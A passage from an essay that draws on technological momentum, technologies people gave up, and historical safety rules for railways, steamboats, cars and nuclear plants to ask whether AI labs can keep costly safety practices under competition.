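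One of Hughes's examples comes from German chemistry. During the First World War, BASF built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. After the war, BASF had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. BASF merged into IG Farben, which had invested too much in synthetic petrol to give it up easily when oil became cheap around 1930. In 1933 IG Farben signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed the price and sale of its petrol.

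Hughes argued in an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* that society shapes a technical system more when the system is young, and that the system shapes society more when it is mature. A town planning its first power station can choose who will own it and whom it will serve. Fifty years later, factories, homes and jobs depend on those choices, so a new mayor can't easily change them.

Momentum differs from determinism because it comes from people's investments, careers and laws rather than from the technology itself, and a different group could have created momentum behind a different system. Momentum doesn't require competition either, since a monopoly can be just as hard to redirect. Unlike the constructivists, Hughes thought that a system's age and size limit what social groups can do with it. Studies of young inventions will therefore tend to find much more choice than studies of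 old networks.

Large systems can also lose momentum. American carmakers had invested heavily in large cars, but they turned towards smaller ones after the 1973 oil embargo and the rise in fuel prices. So a determined group can still change a mature system, though it may need a crisis to succeed.

### Money that favours speed

AI development is quickly gaining momentum of this kind. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items.

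Money that a company has already spent shouldn't affect what it does next, since it can't get the money back. Spending commitments are different because the company still owes the money. Suppose a company owes $10 billion a year for data centres. If it leaves them idle for six weeks as a precaution, it pays almost $1.2 billion for computing power it doesn't use. A company that rented computing power by the hour would lose sales during the same pause, but wouldn't have that bill.

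However, delaying the training of a new model leaves the data centres idle only if the company has no other use for them. It can use the same chips to serve customers or test its existing models. A halt to an existing service, or a long delay to a release that was supposed to pay for the buildings, is harder to absorb. The commitments should therefore make companies more reluctant to accept safety methods that reduce sales than methods that only change how the chips are used.

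Chipmakers, builders, power companies, lenders and towns that have granted permits also come to rely on AI companies to keep growing, and they can pressure a government that proposes to slow that growth. Some of this pressure isn't due to competition between labs, since a single company with the same leases and no rivals would also want to keep its data centres busy. So not all of the effect of this investment should count as support for the weak claim. Still, the companies would probably have committed less if they hadn't feared falling behind one another.

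The reactor case suggests another danger, that labs could become locked into a kind of AI that is harder to control than an alternative. Frontier labs build broadly similar neural networks with similar chips and software, and each generation of engineers learns from the last. A new kind of AI that was easier to understand and control but weaker at first would be in the position of B in Arthur's example where everyone chooses A. Like the gas refrigerator, it might lose before anyone had spent enough to improve it.

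### How safety practices become hard to remove

Safety practices can become entrenched in the same way. Suppose a lab spends $20 million a year on a system that monitors its models. Its security team uses the records to find intruders, its engineers use them to trace faults, and the lab has promised them to customers in its contracts. Replacing these functions would cost $50 million, so removing the system would take two and a half years to pay for itself. In an industry where rivals are a few months apart, few managers would remove it. If the lab had instead added a separate filter at the same yearly cost, and nothing else depended on it, removing the filter would save money immediately.

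Entrenchment has limits, which depend on how much a practice costs to keep compared with how much it costs to remove. If the monitoring system cost $200 million a year, the lab would recover the cost of removing it in three months.

Safety methods may also have increasing returns. When several labs use the same test, outside testers have to learn it only once, buyers can compare the results, and each lab benefits from the faults that the others find. But the same effect can keep anyone from adopting a method first. Puffert describes farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields ruins the method. Likewise, if only one lab reports its accidents, it may look more dangerous than its rivals, whereas no lab would stand out if they all reported.

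Law is the clearest way to entrench a practice, and some AI safety practices are already written into law. After Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own. In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. Anthropic had supported the bill partly because it would formalise what leading labs were already doing. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to having a safety framework. Lawmakers would have found it harder to require such a framework if no company had already written one.

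The California law makes it much harder for a company to drop its safety framework than to weaken it. Each company sets the level of risk it will accept, and it can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February. The law still required the company to have a framework, but it did not require that commitment. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

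Even so, a legal duty creates jobs for people who write the reports, check them and advise on them, and these people have reasons to defend the duty. Hughes calls this momentum, and it can preserve a poor practice as well as a good one. Britain's wagon rules, which began as reasonable protection for the collieries, ended up keeping bad wagons in use. Similarly, a law that required one particular test could keep labs running it long after it had stopped being suitable for their models.

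### Which safety practices should last

If path dependence and momentum are the main forces at work, we would expect labs to keep the safety practices they built early into their training methods, software or legal duties, even when those practices are costly. They would first drop late additions that nothing else depends on. A cheap and uncontroversial check that a lab added last year would be in more danger than an expensive one that its whole release process is designed around. Determinists instead expect labs to drop the most expensive methods first, while constructivists expect them to start with the most disputed ones.

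Demands for safety will probably have more effect while a lab is still choosing its tools and contracts than after it has built a business on them. As labs commit more to data centres, they will probably become less willing to adopt new methods that interrupt the use of those centres, unless an accident or a political crisis breaks the momentum.

A new company should be able to leave out a practice that established labs would find expensive to remove, because it has no old systems to dismantle. If such newcomers take the established labs' customers, the practice won't survive just because it is entrenched in those labs.

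To test these predictions, a researcher would have to record in advance how many tools, contracts, staff and laws depend on each practice, and compare practices that are similarly useful to customers, since labs may keep an early training method only because it makes a better product. Momentum would explain labs' behavior poorly if they dropped practices that much else depended on but kept equally costly ones that they could have switched off in a day.

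## Technologies that were deliberately given up or never adopted

If competition forces everyone to adopt whatever gives an advantage, few competitors should have turned down a useful technology and still done well. Deliberate non-adoption is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is available and seems advantageous. History has many apparent examples, but most are weaker evidence than they seem, because either the technology was not worth adopting or no rival was close enough to take advantage of the refusal.

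### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has compiled what he calls a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, left it undeveloped or abandoned it. He subjectively rates each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI. He also separates restraint chosen by one party alone from restraint coordinated among several parties or imposed by outsiders. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his first essay on the project, published on the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives no rule for including cases.

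Some technologies were only delayed. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people abandoned a plan. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

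Many of these cases don't meet the definition of deliberate non-adoption. The flying shuttle wasn't used before 1733 because nobody had thought of it. The sawmill investors were mistaken about the law, and nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's examples, were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas acknowledges that the motives are hard to untangle. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in "a few cases", and elsewhere political infighting or a belief that the technology wouldn't work.

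He concludes that people have held back more often than their interests would predict or many at the time expected, so we should be less pessimistic about restraint in AI. But he doesn't think it would be easy. When one country or company held back alone, the technology often either needed a long development programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, or was controlled by a single institution. By contrast, several companies build AI, and they can sell each model they build.

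### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main example of a society that escaped competition is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within decades armies were using them in large numbers. Perrin argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. As Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised it, they effectively abolished guns without officially banning them. After Commodore Matthew Perry's American ships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they couldn't defend the country with medieval weapons, and rearmed. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin believed the episode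 proved that people can control technology.

Historians of Japan reject much of this account. Enomoto (2018) collects their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory governed by a feudal lord, owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to keep animals off their crops. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor promptly returned them.

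Demand for new guns did fall. Gunsmiths in Sakai, a major gunmaking centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700, and the designs changed little. The shogunate restricted who could make and buy guns, but demand seems to have fallen mainly because Japan's civil wars had ended. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who says that peace made the country's gunpowder revolution irrelevant.

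Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them for about two centuries, while no foreign power was trying to conquer it. It rearmed when a stronger rival appeared. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this pattern, so the case gives little reason to hope that labs will hold back while their rivals are close.

The corrected history is a better parallel to AI safety methods than Perrin's version, because it shows people controlling a technology they kept using. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought he had selfish tendencies. An order of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that used weapons in disputes over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests. These controls worked fairly well until the nineteenth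 century, when more landless people became outlaws and obtained illegal guns. However, the country was at peace under one government, so a lord who enforced the controls had little reason to fear that a laxer neighbour would overtake him.

### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, when President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that it would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. It had worked on these weapons since the Second World War, and field tests in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread disease over very large areas. But the weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some scientists and officials feared that American research would only show poorer countries how to make a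 cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

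The American policy of giving up these weapons has lasted 57 years. For about twenty of them, the country's main rival was building the weapons the United States had given up, and the United States suffered no visible disadvantage. This is the most awkward of the four cases for a determinist. The obvious reply is that nuclear weapons were a good enough substitute. That fits the argument by Barnett and colleagues that people can restrain a technology when something else does the same job. On this view, nuclear weapons gave the United States the kind of slack that determinists expect to protect costly safety methods in rich labs.

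The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet government violated it on a vast scale for about twenty years, and other countries learned how large the weapons programme was only from defectors. AI labs that promised each other to run a particular test would have the same problem if nobody could check whether they ran it.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963, soon after Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic Concorde, President John F. Kennedy committed the American government to helping pay for a rival. Boeing won the competition with a design for a larger aircraft that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible damage to the upper atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. Supporters warned that foreign manufacturers would take the market, much as people now warn that careless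 AI labs will overtake careful ones. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Boeing had relied on the government for most of the development money and did not continue the project alone.

America's rivals went ahead with supersonic airliners. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered commercial service, all with the British and French national airlines. Boeing sold its much slower 747 around the world. The United States had given up some prestige and a faster Atlantic crossing, but few sales.

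More than fifty years after Congress refused to fund a supersonic airliner in 1971, no American company has one in passenger service. Nobody had to enforce that decision, because no private investor would pay for the project either. In 1973 the government also banned civil supersonic flights over American land. The ban applied to foreign aircraft too, which removed many of the routes Concorde might have flown. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift it.

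The case shows that the supporters' forecast was wrong, but not that a competitor can survive a serious disadvantage, since cancelling the aircraft probably saved money. The supporters treated their rivals' determination as evidence that the aircraft was worth having, when those rivals were also spending public money and may have been making the same mistake. A lab that drops a test because another lab has dropped it could likewise be copying an error.

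### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes can change a child and all the child's descendants. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool developed in 2012, made this practical. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was also born. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In the seven years after his announcement, no other scientist reported the birth of a gene-edited child.

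Laws in more than 70 countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would do this. Clinics also need licences, and scientists need funding and journals that will publish their work, so people who broke the rules could lose their careers even if they avoided prison.

Heritable editing could prevent some inherited diseases, but most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Parents might eventually want to edit for intelligence or height, but these traits depend on very many genes, and any country that hoped to gain from such children would have to wait for them to grow up. As with cloning, a few years of restraint are therefore weak evidence that people would hold back from a technology that brought benefits within months.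 The restraint may also be weakening, since American start-ups raised money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

### Poor bargains and absent rivals

The Amish, Christian communities in North America, are probably the best-known people who review technologies before accepting them. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules, sometimes after watching how a new device affects the members who try it. Many districts keep telephones out of the home but allow a shared one in a shed nearby, so that calls don't replace visits. The Amish have kept rules like these for more than a century while their population has grown quickly. But they trade with the modern economy around them, and the American army protects them. An Amish family can also choose to live on less, whereas a frontier lab that earns less may lose the investors who pay for its next model.

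A case may be poor evidence of restraint under competition because there were no rivals, or because the technology was worse. *Paths Untaken* says that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this very implausible because batteries were poor. He noted that the energy they store for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the technical and cultural reasons can't be separated, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand. The same reader added that more investment might have produced better batteries sooner.

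The history of the gas refrigerator gives that reply some support. But the reply supports the view that society shapes technology; it doesn't show that anyone deliberately went without a technology they wanted. Drivers who bought a petrol car in 1910, for example, were choosing what they wanted.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* had just three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also listed biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group had not yet investigated.

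The potential benefits in these three cases are large. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But he isn't sure who would have received the gains, which he considers the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing, and it's unclear that Pfizer would have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner. By contrast, an AI lab that skips a test and releases a model early collects the revenue itself.

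### Maas's reply to people who dismiss cases

People can make determinism impossible to refute by repeatedly finding reasons to exclude awkward cases. Maas discusses this in *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series of essays on how far technology could have developed differently. He has collected surprising differences between premodern societies, and finds that people often dismiss them on the grounds that those societies weren't "true" technological civilisations. The title adapts an old joke about a man who says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, on hearing of one who did, replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

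Maas finds none of the tests people use to exclude a society defensible. If we count only societies that had monuments, roads and standing armies, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations develop them. If we count only those that left impressive remains, we favour people who built in stone. The Kushan, for example, built wooden towers of perhaps 400 to 700 feet in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. The most serious test is whether a society helped to bring about the industrial revolution, after which Heilbroner's economic force field is supposed to have made technical change more predictable. But historians disagree about what caused that revolution. Depending on the answer, the relevant technologies might be mining, printing or a whole range of manufacturing methods, so we can't use this test to decide which societies to leave out.

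He concludes that researchers should admit premodern cases and weigh each on its merits, though he accepts that we can probably learn more about our own society from recent ones. That seems right, so researchers shouldn't dismiss Tokugawa Japan just because it was long ago. They can still discount it for having had no close military rival, because the claim about AI labs is about rivalry. They can check whether a case had a close rival before knowing how it turned out, and can apply the same check to a twentieth-century airliner. The variety of premodern technology is also more relevant to whether inventions come in a fixed order than to whether competitors can refuse one without falling behind.

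### How often do people refuse?

Even if all 160 cases were perfect examples of restraint, we couldn't tell from them how common restraint is, because nobody has counted how many strong temptations people faced. Resisting 160 times would be a rate of 80% if there had been 200 temptations, but only 1% if there had been 16,000.

Maas argues that the count of technologies given up or never adopted is probably too low. The weapons that countries built are well known, while a plan that officials quietly dropped may be mentioned only in a footnote. Historians may also decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so not count it. Both points are sound, but cases where people did adopt a tempting technology are also easy to overlook, because most adoptions are too ordinary for anyone to record as a decision.

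The problem affects research on AI as well. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why developers abandon AI systems. To find cases in one large database of incidents, its researchers searched for words such as "scrapped", "halted" and "withdrawal", and left out systems that developers later reinstated. This is a sensible way to learn why people give up a system, but it can't show how often they do so or how often they change their minds.

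The share of programmes that were given up is easiest to estimate for nuclear weapons. *Paths Untaken* puts the number of national programmes that governments started or considered at between 31 and 38, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. So roughly three in four programmes left no lasting arsenal, even though few technologies offer a bigger military advantage. This is better evidence of restraint than any single case. But many of the countries that stopped had an ally with nuclear weapons, or came under heavy pressure from one, so we can learn more from this figure about what happens when powerful outsiders intervene than about what competitors do when left alone.

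### From refusing a technology to keeping a precaution

None of the four historical cases involved much sacrifice, so they may not show that an AI lab can keep a costly safety method and survive competition. Spending an extra 3% on tests does sound like a smaller sacrifice than giving up a whole class of weapons, since the lab is still building the technology. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons and Boeing kept the 747, whereas a frontier lab that falls behind in AI usually has no other product to live on, unless it belongs to a company like Google.

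In other ways a precaution is harder to keep than a decision to give up a technology. Once Congress had cancelled the supersonic airliner and the engineers had left, restarting would have taken years and a new vote. A lab decides again with every model whether to keep a precaution, and it can quietly shorten a test. A ban on a technology is also easier to check, because people can tell whether a country has a supersonic airliner much more easily than whether a lab tested its model thoroughly. Safety equipment that an industry must fit to products it still sells is a closer comparison for AI safety methods, and so are the controls on Japanese villagers' guns.

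### Conditions for lasting restraint

Writers on restraint often suggest that it lasts when there are few actors, violations are easy to see, the benefits are doubtful or an outsider enforces it. Not all four cases meet these conditions.

| What people gave up | Close rival using it? | Easy to see a violation? | Benefit given up | What kept the decision in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better military guns in Japan | None until the 1850s | Fairly easy | Small in peacetime | The shogunate's controls and isolation |
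| American biological weapons | Yes, in secret | No | Doubtful beside nuclear weapons | American policy and a treaty without inspections |
| An American supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Probably negative | Lack of public money |
| Heritable genome editing | One scientist | Only if someone reveals it | Small so far | National laws, licences and careers |

A small or doubtful benefit is the only condition that appears in every row. Where the benefit was doubtful, restraint on biological weapons lasted even though a rival cheated, and restraint on genome editing has lasted even though many clinics could break the rules. With four cases, this is only suggestive. The benefits may also look smaller now than they did at the time because the decisions lasted.

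Restraint seems to need enforcement when the benefit is large. Korzekwa thinks social norms are most powerful when they support rules that someone can enforce. For example, an executive who built a nuclear plant that violated safety standards would be ruined even if the plant worked. Regulators also have a reason to stay strict, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong and gives them little credit for approving something useful. Norms alone are weaker because governments and companies may break them in secret, and his best example of this is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

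For AI labs, the benefit of moving faster is seldom in doubt, so the other conditions matter more. It helps that there are still few frontier labs. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as the means of building it spread. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but smaller countries are acquiring them quickly, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model on computers in different places. Violations are also hard to see. Korzekwa notes that the construction of a nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. On this evidence, labs should find it easiest to keep precautions that outsiders can check and that they would gain little by omitting. An expensive internal test that rivals can secretly skip should be the hardest to keep, unless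 a government or a customer with access to the lab insists on it.

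## Costly safety equipment in competitive industries

American railways of the 1880s resemble AI labs more closely than a country that gave up a weapon does. They competed for freight, they couldn't leave the business, and each could save money by skipping a precaution the whole industry knew about.

### Brakes and couplers

Brakemen on freight trains of that time ran along the roofs of moving cars and tightened each car's brake by hand. To couple two cars, a man stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket as the cars met, and dropped a pin through the link. In *The Interstate Commerce Commission* (1893), the union leader Eugene Debs quoted official figures showing that, in the year to June 1891, coupling killed 415 railway employees and injured 9,431, and falls from trains and engines killed another 598. According to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), people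 often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had left.

Inventors had remedies for both dangers. George Westinghouse's 1869 air brake let the driver brake every car through a pipe running the length of the train. An automatic coupler locks when two cars bump together, so nobody has to stand between them.

Nearly all American passenger trains had air brakes by about 1877. In 1889, 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. The same companies ran both kinds of train, so the strength of competition alone can't explain the gap. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, gives several reasons. The public campaign for safety began with passenger trains, whose accidents killed customers. Freight cars also travelled all over the country in other companies' trains, and a single car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every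 car behind it. A railway that equipped its own freight cars therefore gained little until the others did the same. The brake also worked badly on long trains, because it took hold at the front well before the rear and the cars slammed into one another. Westinghouse didn't solve this until 1887.

Some railways adopted air brakes anyway. Western lines needed better brakes in the mountains, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75–80% of its freight cars, according to a historical note from Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo. Three of the early western adopters, the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, went bankrupt in 1893. But all three had enormous debts, and the depression of that year ruined many other railways too, so their bankruptcies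 are weak evidence for the strong claim.

Injured workers cost a railway very little. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, explains that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault or was hurt by a fellow employee. A death cost the company perhaps $200. In an April 1892 address to the American Railway Association, reprinted in *American Railway Management*, H. S. Haines said that new couplers for the country's roughly one million freight cars would cost over $25 million. Even if every coupling injury had cost as much as a death, the railways would have paid only about $2 million a year, so the couplers would have taken more than twelve years to pay for themselves in avoided claims. Yet $25 million was only about 7% of American railways' 1891 earnings after operating expenses. They could have afforded the couplers,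 although many owed much of that income to their lenders.

Aldrich writes that the equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and that railways began to install it after 1888 for both reasons. Trials in 1886 and 1887 had shown that the old link and pin wouldn't work on freight trains with power brakes, so a railway that wanted the brakes needed the new couplers too.

Haines had a respectable case against a law. Railway engineers had worked on the problem since 1869. They tested 42 couplers at Buffalo in 1885 and settled on a design by the Janney company, which waived its patent on the shape of the coupling surfaces so that other makers could match it. In October 1890, 48 of the 50 railways voting adopted it as their standard. Massachusetts had ordered safety couplers in 1884 but approved several designs that wouldn't couple with one another. By 1892 about a fifth of freight cars had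 the new coupler. Haines expected railways to soon refuse freight cars without it, as they already did with passenger cars.

The share of rolling stock with automatic couplers had been under 8% in 1889, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, so it had grown by roughly four percentage points a year. At that pace, equipping the remaining cars would have taken about twenty years. Haines said adoption was speeding up, and most new cars had the coupler, so it would probably have taken less time. But he admitted that railways short of money would have to wait. The progress was not entirely voluntary either, because President Benjamin Harrison had been asking Congress for a law since 1889.

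In March 1893, Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It gave railways until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the driver to control each train. The fine was $100 per violation. Two other clauses may have mattered more. One allowed a railway that had fitted enough brakes to refuse cars from other lines that lacked them. The other stopped companies from defending themselves by saying that an injured worker had accepted the risk of illegal equipment.

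Many railways missed the deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* explains that the railways couldn't afford to take unequipped cars out of service in hard times, and regulators extended the deadline to August 1900. By 1910, 99.3% of rolling stock had automatic couplers.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
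| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 35 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The largest single-year drop came in 1894, when the depression had cut traffic and the deadline was still far off, so the law doesn't explain all of the improvement. Railways may also have traded some of the safety gain for performance, since better brakes let them run heavier and faster trains. By Aldrich's figures, trainmen's deaths from coupling and braking fell from about 5 per thousand a year around 1889 to 2.8 in 1901, while their deaths from other causes rose from 3.5 to 4.5. These figures can't show whether heavier and faster trains caused that rise.

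Railways could also comply with the law only on paper. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson lost his hand while joining a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that didn't work together. The railway argued that it had obeyed the law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1904, in an opinion reproduced by Justia, because the law was meant to keep workers from having to go between the cars. An AI lab could likewise run a legally required test in a form that would never catch the danger.

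### Steamboat boilers

Unlike a railway, which lost little when a brakeman died, a steamboat owner usually lost the boat when a boiler exploded. That may be why boilers were becoming safer before there was any effective law. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of western river traffic, finds that boiler safety per person-mile improved steadily from the beginning. But owners still had reasons to take risks, because stronger boilers cost more and a captain who ran at lower pressure arrived later than his rivals.

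Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. It required owners to have hulls inspected every year and boilers every six months, with a $500 penalty, according to a court ruling in Federal Cases. But Stein (1992) writes in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* that the rules were loosely worded and that local judges chose the inspectors. The study of river traffic finds no clear effect of the law on explosions.

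According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress legislated again. The new law set precise standards for boilers, safety valves and pressure, licensed the people who operated passenger boats and created a corps of supervising inspectors. Explosions fell sharply at first. Precise rules and a proper inspectorate therefore worked in the same industry where, within the previous fifteen years, a vague duty with weak inspectors had achieved little.

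According to the study, the government may have done more for safety by paying for boiler research and publishing the results than by regulating boilers. That complicates Feenberg's use of the steamboat as an example of a technical code, because better knowledge had been changing owners' idea of a proper boiler before the law did. The law also had limits. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while carrying several times as many people as it was built for, and more than 1,100 died. The captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler rather than wait for a full repair and lose a lucrative load of returning soldiers.

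### Whether safety sells cars

Car buyers bear much of the harm from an unsafe car, so carmakers should have had a good reason to offer protection. Ford offered it in 1956 under the name Lifeguard Design. Every model had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub, which was less likely to crush the driver's chest. Padding and seat belts cost extra. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* lists belts at $9, though a brochure reproduced in *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives* lists a single belt kit at $5.

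Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, but the evidence for this is poor. American car production fell by about a quarter in 1956 after a record year, so Ford would probably have sold fewer cars whatever it advertised. Comparing Ford with its main rival, Chevrolet, is more useful, and Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* reports that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to it. Most buyers ignored the campaign, but Ford kept the equipment beyond the first year, contrary to what people often say.

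Ford soon stopped advertising safety. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* lists competing explanations: disappointing sales, more exciting models to promote, or pressure from General Motors, whose executives supposedly told Ford that safety was an unsuitable subject for advertisements. If that last story is true, the leading firms suppressed competition over safety rather than being forced by competition to lower their standards. A later study for the U.S. Department of Transportation also examined buyers' misconceptions and the lack of any standard for belts. Buyers in 1956 had no crash ratings to compare and no easy way to tell a good belt from a bad one.

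Seat belts spread once governments required them, first in Wisconsin and other states in the early 1960s and then through a federal standard for 1968 models. Airbags were more expensive and took longer to spread. General Motors offered them on some large cars from 1974 to 1976 but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Carmakers then fought a federal requirement for years, until a 1984 rule began to phase in automatic protection, either an airbag or a belt that fastened itself. Congress required front airbags in every new car from the 1998 model year. No major carmaker failed because of belts or airbags, and foreign firms selling in America had to fit them too, so the rules gave importers no advantage.

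Regulators could also require more than drivers would accept. Many 1974 models wouldn't start until the people in front had buckled their belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year. Even with belts in their cars, only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s, before states began to fine people who didn't. A legal requirement for AI safety methods that users notice, such as filters that block requests, may likewise last only as long as users put up with it.

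### Two industries that tried to regulate themselves

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators of other American reactors saw that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business, and by the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to visit each plant, look for weaknesses and present their findings privately to the plant's top executives.

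James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, pressure from other operators and the effect of its assessments on insurance rates. Operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law requires every other operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers. The commentator Jack Devanney calls this arrangement a suicide pact and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

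INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners, according to the US Congress's auditor, GAO (1991). King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the NRC its findings about a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The two bodies still work together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

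Reactors also went from running about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island to over 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A plant with fewer faults shuts down less often, which means much of what INPO asked for paid for itself. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with banking, count INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons the nuclear industry has managed risk relatively well.

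One serious objection to using INPO as a model for AI labs is that its members barely competed in 1979. Most were local monopolies whose regulators let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so an operator could share what it knew without helping a rival. But about half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the transfers while output rose. INPO, the regulator and the shared insurance were still in place, so her result suggests that competition need not erode safety when all three are present.

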